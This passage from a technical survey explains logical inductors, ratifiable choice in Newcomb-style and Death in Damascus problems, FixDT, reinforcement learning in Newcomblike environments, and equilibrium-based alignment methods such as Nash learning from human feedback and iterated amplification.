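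Searching avoids the problem. At a price of 1/2, the firm buys 0.2 shares and gains 10 cents if the sentence is true. That gain is within the limit on the first three days (50, 25 and 12.5 cents) but exceeds it on the fourth (6.25 cents). A search that tries fractions in order of their denominators would therefore choose 1/2 for three days and 3/5 from the fourth.

The search could fail if a strategy's trades could change discontinuously with price. Suppose the firm buys one share whenever the price is below 0.6 and sells one otherwise. When it buys, it gains more than 40 cents if the sentence is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 60 cents if the sentence is false, so no price keeps its possible gain small. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity condition as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. A trader may still switch from buying to selling over a very narrow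 price range, but at some price in that range it must do neither.

With several traders, the price is a compromise. If another trader buys 0.3 − p shares, total demand is 1.5 − 3p and the price is 0.5. The trader that favours 0.6 then buys 0.2 shares from the one that favours 0.3. If many such sentences turn out to be true, the trader that favours 0.3 keeps losing money, and the budgeter eventually shrinks that trader's trades. Once they are half as large, the price is 0.54. The market therefore comes to reflect the views of traders with a good record.

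### What the prices converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit. Ten other properties that people had wanted from a reasoner about logic follow from these two. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would profit if the property failed.

For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. A theorem's price converges to 1, because otherwise a trader could buy it at a discount every day once the deductive process had published it. If two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices, because any gap would allow a riskless profit.

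A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. This includes the statement that PA is consistent, if PA is consistent. For an inductor based on PA, the price of the statement that a search of a given length will find no contradiction in PA approaches 1, however long the search, but the price of the statement that no contradiction exists converges to a value below 1.

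Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach beliefs that generalise from every instance of a claim to the claim itself while keeping other basic desirable properties, including openness to unproved claims. Some people would want certainty here, since a reasoner that has checked every instance of a general claim should arguably accept it.

### Learning ahead of proof

Limiting coherence alone is easy to achieve. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0 and raise it to 1 on finding a proof, but it would learn nothing about a sentence before then. Logical inductors can learn from patterns earlier. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the probability that a logical inductor gives φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ takes vastly longer than n days to find.

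For instance, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, with no general proof that it does. The claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n but slow to check. After enough confirmed cases, the inductor assigns high probability to new ones long before anyone could run the program on them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying many earlier ones.

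If the truth of the sentences looks random to every efficient trader, their prices approach the fraction of them that are true. The claim that a distant digit of π is a 7 therefore gets a price near 10%, assuming such digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether each whole block is true or false. A price of 50% is reasonable for every sentence, but after a long block of true ones, far more than half of the sentences so far are true. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee. Among sentences priced near 80%, the proportion that are true must approach 80% if it converges, and must otherwise keep returning to about 80%.

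### Prices for sentences about prices

An inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. Suppose today's price for some sentence is 0.75. As the inductor learns the pattern, its price for "today's price for that sentence is between 0.7 and 0.8" approaches 1. If today's price is clearly outside that range, the price of the claim approaches 0.

The diagonal lemma gives harder cases, such as a sentence χₙ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, χₙ would be true and traders would buy it. If it were clearly above, χₙ would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

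An inductor's price on day n is an ordinary fraction, with no need for the infinitesimals that the 2013 probability function required. χₙ is therefore definitely true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can check which. But the price is so close to 80 cents that efficient traders cannot predict which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking a person how likely it is that a precise brain scanner will read their confidence in this very claim as below 80% tomorrow morning.

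When several prices are self-consistent, the logical induction criterion does not select among them. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is above 0.5. A price near 0 makes the sentence false and a price near 1 makes it true, so traders can exploit neither. Different logical inductors can assign different prices to this sentence, depending on details such as how much weight the trading firm gives each trader. The bank run example had the same problem.

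### Trust in later prices

An inductor's price for a sentence today also approaches its current expectation of the price it will assign later. If a rise were predictable, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later, so today's price must already reflect the rise. This holds for any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list, and for any later day that the inductor can compute in reasonable time.

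A stronger result concerns what the inductor would think if it learned its own later opinion. Roughly, for a sentence φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to zero along the sequence. An inductor that now doubts φ would give it a probability of at least about 95% on the assumption that it will later give it more than 95%. This is the kind of trust that the Löbian obstacle denies to an agent that acts only on proofs. The inductor can have it because it needs no proof that its later prices are right.

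A logical inductor would be wrong to trust its later prices unconditionally. Suppose φ is true if and only if its later price is below 0.5. Then φ is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so the inductor rightly gives φ a probability near 0 on that condition. The precise theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one, under which a price barely above p counts only slightly. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

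The theorem compares a single inductor's prices at different times. It does not show that a different system deserves trust, or that an agent would make good decisions by acting on these prices.

### What holds on a particular day

Nearly all these results describe what happens eventually. Even the theorems about the price of φₙ on day n guarantee only that the errors shrink, not when. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so an inductor could set absurd prices for a million years and still meet the criterion.

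The algorithm does have a guarantee that holds every day, but it is very weak. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies together lose at most $2, so a trader k that always keeps its losses below b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, this is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars.

A logical inductor's early prices can violate simple laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works by day 17. It might price ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12. The usual formula would then make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%, so they cap such values at 1.

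No program can calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Suppose one could. Then one could test whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and the other for a price that, for some ε, is at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. If PA proves the sentence, the first search succeeds. If it doesn't, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds once ε is small enough. One of the searches would always end, so a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable in PA, which is impossible.

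The search for prices also takes a huge amount of computation. With 20 sentences and prices in steps of 0.1, there are 11²⁰ possible price lists, or about 7 × 10²⁰, and the market maker may have to check each one in about a million worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical and do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation, but the inductor could then miss more patterns.

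The algorithm also does not show how a reasoner should update on a new piece of evidence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that its way of revising beliefs is not very transparent and that a more principled account may exist.

### From probabilities to decisions

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents logical inductors as a model of bounded rationality that researchers should improve. A theory that predicted how limited reasoners behave would make some machine-learning experiments unnecessary. The 2016 theory has a large gap for that purpose, because an inductor assigns probabilities but does not make decisions, including about what to think about next.

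Some later work keeps the market used in logical induction. *Market Logic I* uses Kakutani's theorem to find prices at which the market maker runs no risk of loss. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* studies inductors that predict each other in a game and respond to those predictions. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by departing from its own part, given what that part reveals about the others. In general, the inductors are less likely to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Even if a game has only one Nash equilibrium, small deviations from it may give the players reasons to move further away.

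Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the traders with hypotheses about how to act. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward and sees what it gets, but it never sees what the other options would have paid. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

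- On average, in the long run, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever larger total.

The agent may ignore an attractive promise only if it has evidence that the promise is false. A computable agent can meet both conditions if the hypotheses are efficiently computable.

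In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Ordinary decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice. If a hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x, its promise is always met. If the digits are unpredictable, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2 also does well in tests. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least about the larger of x and 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much, which requires taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2, with at most rare exceptions.

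The same conditions also work for a decision that refers to the agent itself. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself, because if it knew it would choose A, B would look better. A boundedly rational inductive agent never has to work out what B would have paid. A hypothesis that promises 1 for choosing B fails every test, while one that promises 1/2 for choosing A always succeeds. The agent therefore learns to choose A nearly every time.

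Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of joint play, including correlated patterns, that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. As with self-fulfilling sentences, the rationality condition does not determine which outcome occurs.

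These results also apply only in the limit. An agent that satisfies the conditions may still bet badly on the first digits of π it encounters. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could identify the best way to use a given amount of computing time on every problem.

### Language models and bounded traders

Language models also express degrees of confidence, and a few researchers have studied how consistent these are. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common methods for improving calibration did not reduce these violations. *Toward a Graded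 Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence, and notes that developers do not explicitly train models to keep their probabilities consistent.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) has the closest link to logical induction. It borrows the idea of a limited trader but allows bets on only a few related claims at a time. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.5, a trader can buy a $1 bet on each for 80 cents in total and be sure of receiving $1.

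Dragonevskiy measured the guaranteed profit a bettor could make against four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median profit per dollar staked was at most 2.4 cents. The profit was larger when Dragonevskiy asked the same question in two formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false, averaging 15 cents against the smallest model and 6 cents against the largest.

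Pretraining can produce such gaps even if it works perfectly. Suppose authors who assert a claim write 80% of the training text in one style and 20% in another, and authors who deny it write the rest. The most accurate predictor of the text then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 20 cents and sells it at 80 gains 60 cents whether the claim is true or false. More data from the same sources would not close the gap.

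Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reduce the trader's profit. In half of the runs the model became consistent but less accurate, for instance by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts largely prevented this. The median profit from negations fell from 24 cents to 0.15 cents, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for a model trained on the facts alone. Much of the larger models' apparent coherence was less impressive, because the 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely certain of nearly every answer, right or wrong.

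These tests are much weaker than the logical induction criterion. A model that answers 0.5 to everything offers no sure profit on a claim and its negation, or on two versions of the same question. But a trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' market could buy every newly published theorem from it at 50 cents and profit forever. Dragonevskiy's traders look for contradictions among answers given at one time, whereas a logical inductor's prices must also adjust as more theorems are proved.

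Nobody has shown that a trained language model satisfies the logical induction criterion. No finite set of tests could show whether one does, because any finite record of prices could be followed by prices that satisfy the criterion or by prices that violate it. To apply the theorems to a trained system, researchers would have to show that its learning process, if continued indefinitely, would remove every pattern of error that an efficient trader could exploit.

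## Choices that depend on what the agent expects to choose

A logical inductor can estimate what its own program will decide, but an agent that learns such an estimate may then judge a different decision to be better. The agent's prediction of its own action therefore has to agree with its judgement, given that prediction, about which action is best, which is a fixed-point condition.

### Ratifiable choices

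The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

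Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by what it indicates about the outcome. By this standard, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it causes, and since the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

Richard Jeffrey, who had built the best-known evidential theory, accepted that it chose wrongly here. In 1983 he added a requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent believes it will make it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise version. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it knew it was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

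U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B.

An agent that expects to take one box values taking one at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If it expects to take both boxes, it values taking both at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. An agent that expects both copies to cooperate would rather defect, so only defection is ratifiable. Whether it is rational for the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues to cooperate therefore depends on the dispute over Newcomb's problem. One-boxers point out that they end up richer, and causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even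 though two-boxing is rational afterwards. A designer who writes an agent's program before anyone predicts its behaviour is choosing the agent's disposition at that earlier stage.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could rationally hold the beliefs that Newcomb's problem requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds by explaining in detail how a predictor could be significantly accurate.

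### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no option is ratifiable. In an example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death is in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. Whichever city the man expects to choose, he expects Death to be there and would rather be in the other.

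Suppose survival has a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0, and let a be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Because he trusts Death's prediction, a is also his probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Going there is then worth 10(1 − a) and staying is worth 10a. The two are equal only at a = 1/2, where each is worth 5. A mixed choice is ratifiable if every option it might lead to is best given the mixture, so an even mixture is ratifiable, although choosing either city outright is not.

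Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that could reach this point. The agent starts with a probability for each of its options, computes their expected utilities, and raises the probability of those that look better than average. The change alters its beliefs about the world, so it computes the utilities again. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out one such rule. Let c(A) be the amount by which option A beats the probability-weighted average of all the options, or 0 if it doesn't. The new probability of A is

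(k · p(A) + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c over all options),

where a larger k makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the man begins with a = 0.2. Going to Aleppo is worth 8, staying is worth 2, and the average is 3.2, so c(Aleppo) is 4.8. With k = 10, a rises to 0.459, then to 0.482 and 0.492, and approaches 1/2. With k = 1 he overreacts, and a jumps to 0.862, falls to 0.119, and ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in continuous time always settles in this problem, and that deliberation in separate steps can be made to settle by shrinking the adjustments over time.

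The same rule shows why a ratifiable mixture exists in general. If the expected utilities vary continuously with the agent's probabilities, so does the update, and Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. Suppose some option beat the average at that point. The options with positive probability cannot all beat their own average, so at least one of them would have c = 0. The denominator would exceed k, so that option's probability would fall, and the point would not be fixed. So no option beats the average, and every option with positive probability has the same expected utility.

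Continuity matters here as it did for the traffic service. If Death goes to Aleppo whenever a is above 1/2 and to Damascus otherwise, no mixture is ratifiable. Even at exactly 1/2, Death is in Damascus, so fleeing to Aleppo is better.

### What a mixture tells the agent to do

A belief of 1/2 in each city doesn't settle where the man goes. Armendt regards the two options as tied at that point, so the man may pick either. But as soon as he sets off for Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, while James Joyce accepts the regret but denies that it makes the choice irrational. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the argument for a mixed decision relies on a miscalculation of expected utility.

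The calculation certainly fails if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end. Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that remaining undecided then means certain death, so on the scale above it is worth 0 instead of 5. The undecided man doesn't know where Death is, so either city still looks worth 5 and he has reason to commit to one. Once he does, the other looks better. The existence proof does not apply here because it assumes that a mixture is worth the average of its options.

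The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that treating indecision as a third option restores an equilibrium, an even split between the two cities. But such a theory both requires the man to be undecided between the cities and forbids it.

Schwarz's other example has a terrible ratifiable option. The predictor is now a god who can also foresee how indecision ends, and there is a third city, Homs, where the traveller will be tortured. If the god predicted Homs, he has arranged to poison everyone in the other two cities.

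| Choice | God predicted Aleppo | God predicted Damascus | God predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

A traveller who expects to go to Homs also expects poison elsewhere, so Homs is ratifiable, even though going there means a loss of 20 units. Aleppo and Damascus are not ratifiable, although going to either would probably mean a loss of only 1. Schwarz is unsure what to say about this case. Gallow would choose by how much good each choice appears to do. A traveller who picks Aleppo will believe it is 9 units better than Homs, while one who picks Homs will believe it is only 5 units better than the alternatives, so Gallow recommends Aleppo or Damascus. If the poison did 30 units of harm instead of 25, Gallow would recommend Homs.

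### FixDT: choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

*On decision-prediction fixed points* points out that if an agent models itself well enough to predict its next action, it has in effect decided on that action. Around 2023, Demski drew on ideas from Garrabrant and others to describe FixDT, a decision theory based on this observation.

A FixDT agent chooses what to believe. Its options are probability distributions p over everything that might happen, including its own movements. It also has a function b, where b(p) is what it expects to happen if it adopts p. The theory imposes two conditions:

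- p must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- Among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

Brouwer's theorem supplies at least one fixed point if its conditions hold.

Suppose engineers wire a robot's motor to run exactly when the robot is confident enough that it will run. Certainty that the motor will run and certainty that it won't are both self-fulfilling, so the robot controls the motor by choosing which to believe. The robot doesn't need to be given a list of actions, because an action is any part of the world that depends on its beliefs.

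In the bank-run example, a FixDT forecaster that published its beliefs and wanted to protect depositors would choose 0.1 from the self-consistent forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Its advantage over the score-maximising oracle is that it uses preferences only to choose among accurate beliefs, so it cannot give up accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. If b is a contraction, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the forecaster's preferences make no difference.

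Demski mainly worries that an agent could not learn b. Suppose the agent is unsure between the depositors' true response f and a false hypothesis on which any forecast p leads to a run with probability (p + 0.9)/2. It averages the two functions, weighted by its confidence in each. The false hypothesis pulls every forecast towards 0.9, and giving it a weight of 16% is enough to eliminate the average's other two fixed points. The agent then has to forecast 0.9. Runs happen 90% of the time, as both hypotheses predict, so the agent never gets evidence against the false one.

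A commenter compared this to never discovering that some absurd ritual would bring about utopia, which nobody counts against a decision theory. Demski replied that ordinary exploration cannot help, because the agent cannot adopt 0.1 even as an experiment unless it already believes 0.1 is a fixed point. The commenter answered that the agent could test other fixed points and use the results to revise its beliefs about 0.1.

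They also disagreed about fixed points that repel nearby beliefs, such as 0.6 in the bank example. When beliefs are near an attracting point, events fall even closer to it, so hypotheses that pushed beliefs toward the point gain credibility. Near a repelling point, such hypotheses lose credibility because events fall farther from it. Demski therefore expects agents to learn only attracting points, even if those are bad. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with this restriction and sketched how an agent limited to attracting points could learn which of two systems it controls.

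Engineers could make good outcomes into attracting fixed points by building a motor that shifts the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them. Demski objects that the motor would then be making part of the decision. If the shift were strong enough, the motor would make the whole decision, and the robot would again be using an ordinary decision theory.

### What reinforcement learners converge to

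Ordinary learning algorithms also face environments that respond to how they choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cautious self-driving cars. If a car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't notice and caution looks beneficial. But once other drivers know that the cars are always cautious, they cut the cars off.

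In the paper's environments, rewards and transitions can depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor samples its prediction from the policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy always one-boxes and earns 10.

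Bell and colleagues study value-based learners such as Q-learning, which act on estimates of each action's value. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, provided that:

- the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimate tends to 1, or comes as close to the highest as desired;
- the estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges.

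If the limiting policy kept taking an inferior action, a learner with accurate estimates would eventually find the better one and switch. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always yields 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that converges ends up two-boxing and getting 5 instead of 10. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates become accurate.

Kakutani's theorem implies that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy. But that policy may be bad, and a learner may be unable to reach it. The table gives average rewards in five environments. In the coordination game, the agent and a partner with the same policy get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. The asymmetric Death in Damascus gives a reward of 5 instead of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses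 moves with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

| Environment | Ratifiable policies and rewards | Best policy and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always two-box: 5 | always one-box: 10 |
| Coordination game | always a: 2; always b: 1; a with probability 1/3: 0.67 | always a: 2 |
| Death in Damascus | even mixture: 5 | the same |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3: 6.67 | the same |
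| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | even mixture: −3 | any single move every time: 0 |

In the last game, the only ratifiable policy is also the worst. Any single move leads to a draw, but a learner that settles on rock soon discovers that paper would win.

### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random. It cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because that would require choosing each city with equal probability, and at any given moment it strongly favours one. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, as it may, Death finds it almost every time. Its reward is close to 0, while tossing a coin would earn 5 on average.

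A softmax learner can maintain a mixture of actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a temperature that falls towards 0. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues let T fall as n^(−α), where n is the number of rounds, and simulated at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each value of α. The learner reliably reached the 2/3 mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. The curve of success rates had a kink at α = 0.5, where the temperature falls as n^(−0.5), the same rate at which the noise in an average of n rewards shrinks.

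Slow cooling does not always make the policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action environment, the Repellor Problem, in which an action gives more reward when the policy favours the next action in a cycle. Near the even mixture, whichever action is already more likely also gets a bonus. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but learning pushes the agent away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in this environment.

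They conjecture the same for loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Five simulated softmax runs support this, and five ε-greedy runs cycled between moves for longer and longer periods. A further theorem applies to learners that become nearly deterministic. If the long-run frequencies of such a learner's actions converge, all the actions it takes a positive fraction of the time must be equally rewarding when it takes them consistently.

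### Ways around the result

The main theorem does not apply to a learner that explores only finitely many times. Such a learner need only be indifferent among the actions it still takes, so it can settle on one-boxing if it stops trying two-boxing early enough.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor predicts. In most philosophers' versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. As Bell and colleagues note, this setup is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Q-learning learns to one-box because one-boxing is followed by the larger reward.

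Another approach is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. A learner that compared always one-boxing with always two-boxing would see a reward of 10 for the first and 5 for the second. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the 2021 results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that considers a set of possible environments and plans for whichever gives the lowest expected reward. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, goes further by letting the environment simulate the agent, so that rewards can depend on what the agent would do in situations it never meets.

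Language models would be easy to predict in this way. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the probability of each possible answer, like the predictors in the 2021 environments. Anyone who also has the random seed can compute the answer itself, like Schwarz's version of Death, who foresees how indecision ends.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses one-boxing as a trait in its study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The model is instructed to answer questions about Newcomb's problem either as someone who trusts the predictor or as someone who prefers a guaranteed gain. No predictor actually fills the boxes, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would learn to do if one did.

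## Alignment methods justified by an equilibrium

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a value-based learner could settle only on the worst policy. A designer who can choose the game may be able to pick one in which training can settle only where the system behaves well. Several proposals for aligning language models take this approach. Arguments like the one for Nash's theorem usually make it easy to prove that an equilibrium exists, so the disputes are about how good the equilibrium is and whether training reaches it.

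### Preferences that go in a circle

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, the developers fit a numerical reward to these choices, and the model learns to give answers with a high reward. The standard formula for fitting the reward assumes that people pick the answer with the higher reward more than half the time.

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank the answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A. If all pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. A model that always answers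 A then gets the same reward as any other, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use a reward. Two models answer the same question, and each wins with the probability that a random annotator prefers its answer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any other model.

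If a model gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, an opponent that always answers C wins with probability

(2/3)a + (1/3)b + (1/2)c = 1/2 + (a − b)/6.

This is above one half whenever a is greater than b. In the same way, always answering A beats any model with b greater than c, and always answering B beats any model with c greater than a. Only a model that gives each answer one third of the time is beaten by none of the three, so it is the only equilibrium.

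The equilibrium treats the three groups alike, but it reproduces any mistakes they share, because a false answer that persuades most people wins the game.

### The final model and the average model

Suppose developers repeatedly multiply the probability of each answer by e^(6(w − 1/2)), where w is how often that answer beats the current model, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C, C gains at first because it beats A, the most likely answer. C's probability peaks at 0.45 after four updates, B's at 0.54 after eight, and A's at 0.67 after thirteen. The model is moving away from the equilibrium, but the average probabilities over the first twelve updated models are close to the equilibrium, at 0.34 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.30 for C.

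Smaller steps do not fix this. The three exponents always sum to zero, so an update leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged before rescaling. Because the exponential function is convex, the updated probabilities sum to more than 1 unless the three were equal before the update, and rescaling them to sum to 1 shrinks the product. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where the probabilities are equal, so by this measure every update that starts elsewhere moves the model further from it.

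A developer could deploy the average by saving every model and picking one at random for each question, but storing many large language models is inconvenient. Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final model converges. In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues penalise a model for departing from a reference model and train it against a blend of the two. They prove that the final model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The penalty moves the fixed point, as it does in Hardt's retraining example. If the reference model favours A, the new equilibrium is no longer one third each. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists a similar final-model guarantee for Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, a 2025 method that also uses a penalty.

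In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty and use an update that extrapolates from the last two sets of win rates, taking twice the current rates minus the previous ones. They prove that after an initial phase the gap to the original equilibrium shrinks exponentially if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The cycle of A, B and C meets this condition. With steps half as large as before, each update under the simple rule enlarges a small departure from the equal mixture by about 4%, while each update under the extrapolating rule eventually shrinks it by about 5%.

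If we add an answer D that everyone ranks last, no equilibrium uses D, so the theorem no longer applies. A language model can produce a vast number of answers as bad as D. Munos and colleagues' theorem has a different limitation. It treats the model as a table with a separate probability for each answer, but in a neural network, one update changes the probabilities of many answers at once.

### A human consulting copies of the same process

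Comparing answers works only if people can tell which is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated to judge directly. The method builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), and each round gives the human a better assistant.

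The ideal result is a fixed point of amplification, a model that answers every question just as the human would after consulting it. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can pass subquestions to copies of the same process, which can pass on subquestions of their own. The hope is that human judgement governs every step, even when no person could do the whole task.

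If every chain of subquestions ends and the human always responds to the same information in the same way, there is exactly one such fixed point. Questions the human answers alone are at level 0, and every other question is one level above the highest-level subquestion it depends on. A model that imitates perfectly answers level 0 questions correctly after one round, level 1 questions after two, and so on. This resembles the level-by-level calculation for FairBot.

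Loops remove this guarantee. If the human answers "Is this plan safe?" by asking the model the same question and repeating its answer, both yes and no are fixed points. If the human always gives the opposite of the model's answer, neither is a fixed point.

Training also introduces errors. Suppose a human needs three correct answers from the level below to answer a question, and imperfect imitation corrupts 1% of the answers that would otherwise be right. If errors are independent, the model is right 99% of the time at level 0, then 96%, 88%, 67% and 30% of the time at the next four levels.

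The result is very different if the human can check answers against one another. Suppose a model is wrong on a fraction E of yes-or-no questions, the human takes the majority of three independent attempts, and imitation again spoils 1% of the right answers. The next model's error rate is

0.01 + 0.99(3E² − 2E³).

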